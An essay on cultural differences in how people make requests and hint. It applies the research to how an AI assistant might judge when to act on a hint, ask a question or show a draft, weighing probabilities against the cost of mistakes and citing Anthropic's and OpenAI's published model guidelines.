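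Blum-Kulka argues that working out what someone wants is itself a burden. "Could you shorten the introduction?" appears to leave the hearer a choice, but its meaning is immediately clear. A hint also leaves a choice, but the hearer has to work out what the request is. Politeness therefore requires balancing clarity with not imposing.

She also reports that, without context, half of the respondents thought sentences like "Can you open the window?" could be either a question or a request. When the sentence included "please", everyone took it as a request. An assistant can rely on this cue even when it knows nothing about the user.

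Israelis rated hints as less polite than Americans did. Blum-Kulka connects this with *dugri*, or straight talk, which the ethnographer Tamar Katriel had studied in Israel. People who value *dugri* associate directness with sincerity and solidarity, so they may find a hint evasive. Blum-Kulka leaves open whether politeness requires clarity in every culture or whether cultures value clarity to different degrees, and ratings from two languages aren't enough to tell.

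The same reasoning helps explain why a bare imperative can be courteous in one language and rude in another. Languages have different ways of softening requests. English speakers do it largely by phrasing them as questions, so "Move your car" sounds curt beside "Could you move your car?" A German shop assistant can say "Gehen Sie dort drüben hin" ("Go over there") to a customer. The German imperative includes the polite pronoun *Sie*, which is lost in the English translation.

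Russian speakers soften requests partly through intonation. *Perception of prosodic and aspectual cues to politeness in teacher directives* reports an experiment in which native speakers and Chinese learners of Russian rated teachers' requests. Neither group considered the imperatives impolite, and both relied on intonation to judge them. The learners had more trouble with verbal aspect, which shows, for example, whether an action is complete or ongoing. Both cues are lost when a Russian speaker types "Shorten the introduction" in English. An assistant that read the message as irritated would probably be wrong.

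Polish and Russian, which researchers often describe as languages of direct requests, differ from English in the degree of their directness. *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English* (Chałupnik, 2011) summarises earlier work that found more direct requests in Polish, Russian, Spanish, Greek and Hebrew than in English. For *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, Ogiermann (2009) gave English, German, Polish and Russian speakers the same discourse completion task, using a scenario common in earlier research. Speakers of all four languages strongly agreed in using conventionally indirect requests, but differed in the words and grammar they used to soften them.

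In Wierzbicka's Polish example, a dinner invitation translated from English sounds like a genuine question. Some English questions don't work as requests or invitations in Polish, but Polish speakers still use questions to ask for things, so the example is limited evidence of how direct they are. An assistant needs to know which forms are conventional in the language, and a general rule that Polish speakers are direct would be a poor substitute.

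### Politeness as observing one's place

All these comparisons assume that a polite request leaves the hearer some choice. In the late 1980s, several East Asian linguists argued that this assumption is Western.

Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) pointed out that a Japanese speaker can't say even "Today is Saturday" without choosing a verb form that reflects their relationship with the hearer. The plain form *da* suits a close friend, *desu* is more polite, and *de gozaimasu* is very formal. The wrong form can offend even though the sentence is neither a request nor a criticism, and Brown and Levinson's theory doesn't obviously explain why such a sentence needs any politeness.

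Her other well-known example is *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they meet and which means something like "please treat me well". Taken literally, it is a request that imposes on a stranger, which should threaten their negative face. In Japan it is a courtesy, because the speaker honours the other person's position by acknowledging dependence on them.

Sachiko Ide (1989) made a more general distinction between volition and discernment, or *wakimae*. In volition, a speaker chooses a strategy to achieve something, such as softening a request to get a favour. In discernment, the speaker uses the form that the relationship and the occasion call for, much as one follows the rules of grammar. Ide argued that Brown and Levinson had described volition well but mostly overlooked discernment.

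Yueguo Gu (1990) argued that Chinese politeness rests on moral norms, such as being modest about oneself and respectful towards others. In his example, a host shows that a dinner invitation is sincere by repeating it several times despite the guest's refusals. In Brown and Levinson's theory, the host is imposing on the guest's freedom, but Gu argued that a Chinese guest would not normally see it that way. The guest's first "no" may be a ritual refusal. Persian has an elaborate system of this kind, which a later section discusses.

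Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that imposing on someone directly in Japanese or Korean may still be polite if the speaker uses honorific or deferential forms. A Korean user can therefore be deferential and still clear about what they want. An assistant that associates polite wording with hesitation might ask "Would you like me to do that?" when the user has already told it to.

The critics object to different things, and some of their examples fit the original theory better than they seem to. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato (2004) used the formula from the first section, W = D + P + R, to explain honorifics. Suppose an employee tells the company president that today is Saturday. R is close to 0, but D and P are high, so the total weight is high and the employee speaks politely. This explains why the verb form depends on the hearer even when the speaker wants nothing. But it stretches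 the theory, because the formula was meant for weighing face-threatening acts and it is hard to see what the threat is here.

Another reply is that both kinds of politeness exist everywhere. An English-speaking lawyer who says "Your Honour" to a judge is following a rule, not choosing a strategy. In a 1986 study, Ide and her colleagues asked Japanese and American students how they would borrow a pen from different people. The Japanese students agreed more closely than the Americans on which form suited which person, but the person being asked affected the wording in both groups.

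Brown and Levinson claimed from the start that the underlying principles of politeness were universal, but that their application "differs systematically across cultures" and between groups within a culture. Geoffrey Leech and Tatiana Larina take a similar position in *Politeness: West and East*, without insisting on universal principles.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether discernment needs its own theory. For an assistant, the critics' examples matter more than the answer, because they show that polite forms may indicate how a user sees the relationship but not how much the user wants something or how free the assistant is to decline.

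### Requests at the kitchen table

The evidence so far has mostly concerned wording. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people need help, using more than 40 hours of video of everyday life in England, Italy, Poland, Russia, Ecuador, Ghana, Laos and Aboriginal Australia. Most of the people were relatives, friends or neighbours, and the requests were for small, immediate help, such as passing a utensil.

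The researchers found more than 1,000 requests, or about one every two and a quarter minutes. People complied with 79%, declined 10% and ignored 11%. In all eight places, people complied much more often than they declined, whether or not they were related to the person asking.

People also declined requests in similar ways across languages. They gave a reason 74% of the time when they declined, but no explanation when they helped. In 63% of refusals, they gave only the reason and left the other person to infer the "no". The word "no" appeared in at most a third of refusals in any language. Soft refusals are therefore not limited to supposedly indirect cultures, and are normal even for trivial requests between people who know each other well.

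Rossi and colleagues still found some differences between places in how often people ignored requests and in whether they were expected to accept out loud as well as help. But the variation was limited, and Radboud University, where some of the researchers worked, quotes a team member urging more care with claims that emphasise cultural differences.

Culture may still affect how people make larger requests. Passing a spoon takes almost no effort, and earlier research on sharing found more cultural variation when the stakes were high or people were anonymous. For example, someone who asks directly for the salt may hint for weeks before asking to borrow money.

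Requests to an assistant resemble small requests between people in some ways. Shortening an introduction takes an assistant little effort, and most users expect it to comply. This suggests that cultures may differ less in how people ask an assistant for edits than in how they ask a colleague for a favour, although the recordings don't include conversations with software.

### What the popular labels predict

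Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context communication often appears as a ranking of countries. Popular versions put Japan, the Arab world and Latin America towards the high-context end, and Germany, Scandinavia and the English-speaking countries towards the low-context end. Trainers use the ranking to predict who will be indirect.

In the questionnaire results, Argentinian Spanish speakers were about four times as likely as Australians to make a direct request. CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes Australian English as the least direct variety in a comparison that also included American English, Hebrew and Canadian French. Conventional indirect requests and hints together made up 90% of the Australian answers. CARLA adds that being less direct doesn't make Australians more polite than the others.

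Hall's ranking of cultures arguably describes how much people rely on shared background, not how they phrase requests. An imperative between close friends, for example, is direct but relies on a lot of shared background. An assistant therefore can't use the ranking to decide how to read a request.

The evidence for the ranking is also weak. Peter Cardon (2008) reviewed 224 articles from business and technical communication journals and found that researchers had tested few of the claims based on Hall's model. Their tests often failed to support the model, particularly on directness. Markus Kittler and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the classification of countries was based on inadequate evidence.

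Even a sound ranking would describe averages, and people within a country differ a great deal. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman (2016) combined hundreds of studies of work-related cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. The figure for directness could be higher or lower, since values are not the same as habits of asking. But directness also clearly varies within groups. In the business emails, Hofweber found that senior employees were more direct than junior ones, and that the size of this effect depended on gender and language background.

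The distinction between Ask Culture and Guess Culture has even less research behind it. No survey seems to have measured how many people belong to each group, or whether people form two groups. Rossi and colleagues' recordings are mild evidence against a sharp divide, because people in every place recorded made small requests constantly. But Donderi's comment was about asking to stay in someone's apartment, and people who would only hint at a request that large may still ask directly for small things like the salt.

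The closest measure of whether someone is an Asker or a Guesser is probably a questionnaire that the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published in 1997. It asks people how often they speak indirectly and how often they look for indirect meanings in what others say, and scores these habits on separate scales. A Guesser is supposed to do both, but someone may look for a hidden request in every remark and still ask for things outright. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who asks directly will take its remarks at face value.

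### A weak starting assumption

An assistant can still use its knowledge of a language, most reliably to recognise conventional forms, including those that users carry over into English. How well it does this depends partly on its training. In the READI test of indirect requests, most models did worse in Korean than in English, but Kim and colleagues found that two Korean-specific models, HyperCLOVA and KoLLaVA, did as well or slightly better in Korean. The comparison is rough because the Korean and English items were different, but it suggests that general models may lean towards English conventions when interpreting requests.

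Generalisations about how often a group hints are much less useful. Suppose, generously, that 60% of users who write in one language are hinters and 40% in another. With the other invented numbers from the previous section, the chance that "The introduction feels a bit long" is a request for a cut is 0.59 for a user in the first group and 0.51 for a user in the second. The 20-point difference between the groups changes the estimate by only 8 points, much less than learning about a strict word limit did.

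An assistant that has to guess a user's cultural group from a name or an unusual phrase has even weaker evidence of how direct that user is. The guess may be wrong, and a user who notices it may reasonably be offended. The language of the conversation is safer evidence because the user chose it, but English in particular has so many second-language speakers that it reveals little about how direct any one user is. If the assistant starts from a group average at all, it should let a few messages from the user outweigh it.

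## Judging how a particular user speaks

A few messages from a user can tell an assistant more about how that person asks for things than their language or nationality can. An assistant may have up to five kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. What the user has said about it, such as "If I point out a problem, just fix it."
2. The user's corrections, such as "I only said it was long. Please put it back."
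3. How earlier hints turned out.
4. The language of the message.
5. The user's nationality or name.

A user's stated preference comes first because the assistant can apply it without guessing what kind of speaker the user is. But the preference may not apply to everything. Someone who is happy for an assistant to fix typos unasked may not want it to delete paragraphs. Similarly, a user who says "Be direct with me" is asking for blunt replies, but may still hint when making requests.

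Corrections are nearly as useful because they show which way the assistant went wrong. "Please put it back" means it treated a remark as a request, and "Yes, so cut it" means it missed a request. Corrections are also common. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. About half contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those, the user had left something unspecified and the model misread what they wanted. Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing.

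In the other conversations, users did things like changing the subject or leaving the model to try again. An assistant therefore learns little when a user doesn't object, which is why the outcomes of earlier hints rank third. A user who keeps an edit may not have noticed it, and one who undoes it may have wanted a better edit. The clearest case is a user who hints, gets no edit and then asks for one outright.

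The language a message is written in helps the assistant recognise conventional requests but, as the previous section showed, reveals little about how often the user hints. Nationality and names are the weakest evidence because they suggest only how a group speaks on average, and the assistant often has to guess the group.

### How quickly a user's record outweighs an average

Suppose again that 60% of users in one group and 40% in another are hinters. A user from each group writes "The introduction feels a bit long" and later confirms that they wanted a cut. With the invented likelihoods used earlier, a hinter is ten times as likely as a direct speaker to want a cut and hint at it in those words. The confirmed hint therefore multiplies the odds that each user is a hinter by 10.

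Suppose also that direct speakers who want an edit ask for it outright 60% of the time, and hinters 20% of the time. Each outright request then divides the odds that the user is a hinter by 3. The table shows the resulting chance for each user.

| What the user has done | User from the 40% group | User from the 60% group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 60% |
| Hinted once and confirmed it | 87% | 94% |
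| Hinted twice and confirmed both | 99% | 99% |
| Asked outright once | 18% | 33% |
| Asked outright three times | 2% | 5% |

After two confirmed hints, the group the user came from hardly matters. A remark that turns out not to be a request doesn't change the chance that the user is a hinter, because in this example hinters and direct speakers make such remarks equally often.

Real evidence would add up more slowly, because someone may hint about a colleague's draft but give orders about their own, and several remarks about one document are not independent evidence. But even if each confirmed hint only tripled the odds, three would raise the probabilities for the two users to 95% and 98%.

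A user's name has much less effect. Suppose an assistant guesses users' groups from their names and is right 70% of the time. If a name suggests the group in which 60% of users are hinters, the chance that this user is a hinter is only 54%. The chance that the remark is a request for a cut is then 57%, compared with 55% for a user the assistant knows nothing about.

People from similar backgrounds also differ widely in how they address the same assistant. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) analysed 30 chats in which native English speakers from the UK and US followed recipes with a cooking assistant that a person secretly operated. They sorted the users into four styles. Sixteen users were "hyper-efficient" and often typed just "next" to move on. Seven were polite and engaged, and hinted with messages such as "I think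 i'm ready to move to the next step". Six asked many questions and were moderately polite. The last user often thanked and praised the assistant, and also apologised to it.

The sample is too small to show how common each style is, but an assistant could have learned more from the first time a user said "next" than from knowing that the user was British.

### Whether people hint to machines

The politeness formula in the first section predicted that people would rarely hint to software about small edits, and their tone with assistants is at least consistent with this. Shao and colleagues classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports neutral language in 95% of cases and polite language in just under 5%. Both studies found little politeness, though the difference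 between "blunt" and "neutral" probably comes more from the labels than from the users.

A blunt message can still be indirect, however. "Too long", for example, doesn't say what the assistant should do. Coelho (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which native German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robot arm that could supposedly hold a conversation. They gave the robot more commands and conventionally indirect requests. With a human partner, they asked for information more often and softened their requests in subtler ways. This helps assistants, since commands and conventional requests are the easiest kinds to recognise.

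Comparisons between languages need more care. Seok and colleagues (2022) compared how Korean and American speakers make requests to robots, building on an English-language study by Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* A count of indirect requests would miss the politeness that Korean speakers express through honorifics. *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness* analyzes requests by 50 native Korean speakers and describes how they adjust honorifics and directness together.

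People leave a lot unsaid when they write to assistants, and they seem to be doing so more often. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Indirect requests rose from 34% to 42% of all requests, and politeness markers became less common. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points towards prompts that left the requested action implicit.

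These figures don't show that users are hinting more in the sense used here. Šekrst and Karlić counted "Can you translate this song?" as indirect, along with fragments such as "translate song" and song lyrics pasted in without instructions. Someone who pastes in lyrics is probably saving effort, not protecting anyone's face. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can work out from a short prompt. The prompts also came from conversations people chose to share publicly, which may not be typical.

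An assistant should therefore expect many messages that require some inference but relatively few polite hints. A user who types "intro too long" to save time is less likely than someone who habitually hints to mind if the assistant says plainly that it has shortened the introduction.

### Why a short message says little about the user

People write differently to a program than to a person. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots based on language models. A model rated the messages to humans as 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more fluent, but its ratings for clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly.

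Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting customers' terse messages in the style people use with human agents before having a model classify what the customers wanted. This reduced accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed useful clues. Training the model on a mixture of terse, ordinary and formal messages improved accuracy by 2.9%. An assistant probably does better to learn what terse messages mean than to rewrite them politely first.

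Politeness also fades during a session. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,684 people, who became less polite to an AI system over time, with a brief recovery when they started a second task. Their politeness declined faster than in a set of conversations between people, but it lasted longer when the system had a human face as its icon. If a user writes "Could you please shorten this?" at nine o'clock and "shorter" at ten, the assistant shouldn't conclude that they are annoyed or have become a more direct person.

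A second language can have a similar effect. In *Politeness in Korea and America*, Song (2014) compared requests by native English speakers with English requests by Korean learners. The results suggest that writing in a second language affects how people express politeness, in addition to any effect of culture. A learner may know "Shorten the introduction" but not the phrases a native speaker would use to soften it.

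### Knowing a user's background and using it

An assistant may have relevant information about a user and still not use it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 invented conversations in which the user appears to come from one of ten countries. For example, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer this user in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit.

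The best model from each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time with one cue and almost always with two. But the models' choice of units improved much more slowly. They could infer that a user was French and had learned that the French use Celsius, but often failed to combine these facts when choosing units.

Step-by-step prompting largely fixed this. When prompted to infer the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units at least as reliably as they identified the country. Smaller models still had trouble.

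CAPRI tests measurement units, not directness. Units suit the test because most countries have one standard system, though some, such as the UK, mix systems. French users have no standard way of asking for a shorter introduction, so a model could identify their country correctly every time and still misread their hints.

The gap between knowing how a user speaks and using that knowledge may be more relevant. An assistant might have a note that a user's remarks are usually requests but fail to apply it to the next one. It might help if the assistant first recalled how the user has asked for edits, then interpreted the message. CAPRI doesn't test this step, which could also make an assistant apply a stereotype more consistently.

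In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) show that a first name can be enough to trigger such stereotypes. They gave language models a user's first name and then asked everyday questions about food, clothing and traditions. Across 900 names from 30 countries, the models often tailored their suggestions to the culture they associated with the name. Korean, Russian, Indian and Japanese names had some of the strongest effects. With Llama, Korean and Russian names made suggestions from the matching culture more common by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points.

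Names are often misleading because people migrate, grow up in mixed families or adopt names common in their new country. A user called Ji-woo who grew up in Leeds may just want ideas for dinner. Assistants can also easily learn a user's name. Pawar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories.

The experiment didn't test whether names affect how models interpret requests. If they do, users may have trouble noticing. Ji-woo would see at once that every suggested dish was Korean, but she probably wouldn't guess that the assistant had shortened her introduction because it assumed she tends to hint.

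### The cost of one default style

An assistant could avoid stereotyping by treating everyone the same, but this also has a drawback, particularly when it writes for the user. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American workers, who wrote in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor, one asking for a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing. They wrote the first email without help. For the other two they received AI drafts, one direct and one more indirect and deferential, which they could edit freely.

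The researchers scored each email by the number of markers per 100 words that showed indirectness or an effort to impose less on the reader. When writing without AI, Japanese participants scored significantly higher than Americans. The difference came mainly from apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely", so it reflects deference more than hinting. A deferential email can still make a clear request.

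The table shows how much the average score changed from the email written without AI.

| | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' emails changed much more when the draft didn't match how their group usually wrote. This is partly because between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the drafts. The emails therefore mostly took on the drafts' style, and a draft further from someone's usual style was bound to cause a larger change. People did little to change the style back. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the deferential one (87% compared with 90%), but their edits were far from enough to restore their usual style.

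The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on everyday email. The researchers chose the drafts for maximum contrast, and no supervisor received the emails. They also left out people who didn't request both drafts, which excluded 50 of 139 Americans but only 3 of 89 Japanese participants. Some Americans who requested neither draft said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

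Still, a poor default may lead a Japanese employee to offend their boss by sending the direct draft, or make an American who sends the deferential one seem oddly apologetic. The default also depends on the language of the prompt. The researchers' candidate drafts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words when generated from Japanese prompts, compared with 7.8 from English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks in English for an email to their boss may therefore get a less deferential draft than if they had asked in Japanese.

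If an assistant drafted many of a user's sent emails, it will partly be learning its own style when it studies them to learn how the user writes. What the user types in the chat is better evidence. In *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, Chang and Wang (2025) studied 8,011 conversations with people born in 75 countries and found that AI agents adapted their word use to users more often than users adapted to them.

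### A first message with no cues

Suppose a new user pastes in four paragraphs and types "intro too long". The assistant has no stated preference, corrections or earlier hints to go on. It could interpret the message as follows:

1. Look for a conventional request, including forms carried over from another language. If there is one, the user's style hardly matters. Here there isn't.
2. Consider the task. The user pasted in the text and asked nothing else about it, so they probably want something done. A word limit would make a cut more likely still.
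3. Treat the user as equally likely to be a hinter or a direct speaker. Leave their name and presumed nationality out of it.
4. Ignore the missing "please", capital letter and verb. Most people write to assistants this way.
5. Treat the resulting interpretation as provisional, and let the user's next message change it.

The last step matters because early habits may be hard to change. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) measured how closely each message resembled the previous speaker's in vocabulary, style and emotion. In conversations with ChatGPT, the similarity at one turn predicted the similarity at the next about nine times as strongly as in conversations between people. They suggest that the level of adaptation set early in a chat tends to persist. Their evidence concerns wording rather than how the assistant interprets requests, but an early misreading could persist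 similarly.

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, recommend a similar approach to unfamiliar cultures. They argue that no collection of cultural facts can cover every group an assistant will meet, so the assistant should be able to notice when someone communicates in an unfamiliar way, check what they mean and learn quickly.

If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, it should record what happened rather than a judgment of the person. A note such as "Said the introduction was too long and wanted it cut" is useful the next time the user comments on a draft. A note such as "Prefers indirect communication" could lead the assistant to look for hidden requests in everything the user writes.

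## Deciding whether to answer, ask or act

With the invented numbers used earlier, there is a 0.55 chance that a new user who writes "The introduction feels a bit long" wants a cut. The assistant has four main ways to respond:

1. Reply literally, by agreeing or disagreeing that the introduction is long.
2. Shorten the introduction in the document, say that it took the remark as a request, and explain how to undo the change.
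3. Write a shorter version and show it beside the original, which stays as it was.
4. Ask whether the user would like a shorter version.

The assistant under-reads the user if it replies literally when they wanted a cut, and over-reads them if it makes an edit when they didn't. Asking avoids both errors, but it takes the user's time and makes someone who usually hints state a wish they may have preferred to leave unstated. The best choice depends on how likely it is that the user meant a request and how bad each mistake would be.

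### The act-or-ask threshold

Consider only acting and asking at first. Let *p* be the chance that the user meant the remark as a request, C<sub>wrong</sub> the cost to the user of an action they didn't want, and C<sub>ask</sub> the cost to them of dealing with a question. Suppose that acting costs nothing if the user did want it, and that an answer always settles the matter. The expected costs are then:

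- **Act:** (1 − *p*) × C<sub>wrong</sub>
- **Ask:** C<sub>ask</sub>

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower than C<sub>ask</sub>, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − C<sub>ask</sub> / C<sub>wrong</sub>

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so C<sub>ask</sub> can be set to 1. If the user can undo an unwanted edit in a few seconds, C<sub>wrong</sub> might be 2. The threshold is then 0.5. The probability of 0.55 is just above it, so the assistant should shorten the introduction. The expected cost of acting is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than the cost of asking.

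Suppose the user writes "These old drafts are cluttering up the folder", and there is again a 0.55 chance that they want the assistant to delete the drafts permanently. A wrong deletion might carry a loss of 10. The threshold for acting then rises to 0.9 and the expected loss from acting to 4.5, so the assistant should ask.

Questions may be a greater burden for a habitual hinter. Suppose the assistant knows that the user is a hinter, which raises *p* to 0.69, and that the burden of spelling things out is 2 for this user instead of 1. The threshold for the edit falls from 0.5 to 0, so asking about the introduction is never worthwhile. The threshold for the deletion falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, which is still above 0.69. The burden would have to exceed 3.1 before it made sense to delete the drafts without asking. A user's dislike of questions is therefore a good reason to skip them before a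 small edit, but not before a deletion.

### Replying literally and showing a version

Evaluating the other two responses requires two more estimates. A user who wanted a cut but gets only a literal reply has to ask outright or do without, which might be a loss of 2. Looking at a shorter version might be a loss of 0.5, whether or not the user wanted it. The table gives the expected loss from each response for users from the earlier examples. The last column is for an action the user can't undo, such as sending the shortened report to a client.

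| User | Chance of a request | Reply literally | Show a version | Ask | Edit | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct speaker | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 8.20 |
| Unknown | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Hinter | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Hinter who mentioned a strict word limit | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

The assistant should reply literally to the direct speaker, show a version to the unknown user and to the hinter, and make the edit for the hinter who has a word limit. With these penalties, showing a version is best whenever the chance of a request is between 0.25 and 0.75. Before an irreversible action, showing a version remains best until that chance reaches 0.95.

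Showing a shortened version works well because it helps the user who wanted a cut and barely bothers the one who didn't. It also works as a question, since the user can accept the new text or ignore it. But some requests would take much longer to carry out and review. If a user remarks that nobody ever analysed last spring's survey, it would be better to ask whether they want an analysis, because doing one could take an hour of computing and produce a ten-page report for them to read.

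### How people decide

People seem to weigh similar things when they choose between asking and acting. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people a set of scenes. In one, a customer who may want either a cocktail or a soft drink asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Uncertainty about the customer's preference made people more likely to list all the drinks when the bar had only four, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted when it had eight.

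In a second experiment, people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. They were much more likely to ask which cabinet if there were two than if there was one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. They were also somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

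The researchers explain these choices by expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the simple case above, the expected regret of acting is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>wrong</sub>, so their model and the threshold compare the same quantities. However, the participants responded to plain questions and orders, not hints, and the experiments didn't vary the social risk of asking, such as looking incompetent to a superior.

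### What the formula leaves out

The threshold is based on the assumption that answers always help. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), which calls this kind of threshold classical, drops that assumption for a robot that has to diagnose why it failed to lift something. The person it asks may give an answer that doesn't help or that leads to the wrong repair. A wrong repair adds a penalty of 10, and asking adds a penalty of 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average total penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the average is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

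The threshold in this example is 0.59, while the simple formula gives 0.7. If the penalty for asking is only 1, as with the old drafts, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Unreliable answers make asking less valuable, so the assistant needs less confidence to act.

An assistant can also look for the answer before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a busy person. The greater the burden of a question on that person, the longer the agent should search. In one example, it should ask at once if the burden is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An assistant that is unsure whether a comment about the introduction is a request could check the assignment for a word limit before asking the user. Finding a limit would make a request more likely, though the assistant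 can't confirm what the user meant from a file.

Another omission is the user's ability to correct mistakes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that accounts for this. The assistant considers several things the user might want, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and estimates how good the final result would be in each case. It asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after subtracting the costs.

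In tests on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences of simulated users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first, because the correction gave it the same information.

But this works only if users notice mistakes and point them out, and the previous section showed that they don't always do so. Users who usually hint may be especially reluctant to complain, so an assistant that relies on corrections could serve them worst.

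The formula also works only if *p* is accurate. Earlier evidence suggested that language models are overconfident about what a speaker means. A model that treats a 0.55 chance as 0.95 will exceed even the threshold for deleting files. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that the harms may not fit on one scale, since an overly long answer wastes time but breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible.

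### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should interpret requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content, so making them would be too liberal.

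The constitution also covers unrequested work. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. More generally, it should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

These two instructions conflict in the case of the long introduction. A request for a cut is the most plausible interpretation, at 0.55, but the remark is also genuinely ambiguous. Claude would have to use its judgment, which the document generally favors over strict rules. The threshold is one way to make that judgment, since it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

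OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) says the model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. For example, a user who pastes in an error message without comment probably wants an explanation. If the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should also avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want what an average, reasonable person would want.

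The rules are stricter when the model can act outside the conversation. If a user describes a difficult situation with a peer, the model can give advice but must never message the peer on its own initiative. It must keep to a "scope of autonomy", an understanding with the user about which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. It needs approval to go beyond this scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

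OpenAI also wants the model to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotions. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show a list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. This user asked for deletion outright, so the assistant would need to take at least as much care with a user who only hints that their inbox is cluttered.

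The scope also shouldn't be so narrow that the user has to confirm every trivial step, because people may then start approving everything automatically. Asking about a comma now can make a later question about deleting files less effective. The threshold doesn't account for this drawback of asking.

OpenAI's later explainer, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, likewise calls for models to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

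The two companies' rules for interpreting requests mostly agree, and neither set includes a numerical threshold. The main difference is that OpenAI treats permission to act as a separate question from what the user probably wants. In one of its examples, the user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically, and the assistant edits the code directly. A similar setting in a document editor would give the assistant better grounds for shortening the introduction after a hint than it would have in an ordinary chat.

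### Why a hint seldom justifies an irreversible action

A hint can be enough for a draft or an edit that the user can undo, but rarely for sending, buying or permanently deleting something, partly because hints seldom provide enough evidence. With the earlier numbers, the probability that a user wants a cut is only 0.89 even for a known hinter who has mentioned a strict word limit, just below the 0.9 threshold. If the user asks "Could you shorten the introduction?", the probability is 0.95 even for an unknown user.

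Another reason concerns authority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an AI agent, meaning an assistant that acts through software tools, may rely on an assumption. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent may cancel a reservation in any of three situations:

- It has seen that only one reservation fits.
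- It has asked, and the user has said which reservation to cancel or told it to go ahead.
- It tells the user that another reservation also fits while it can still undo the cancellation.

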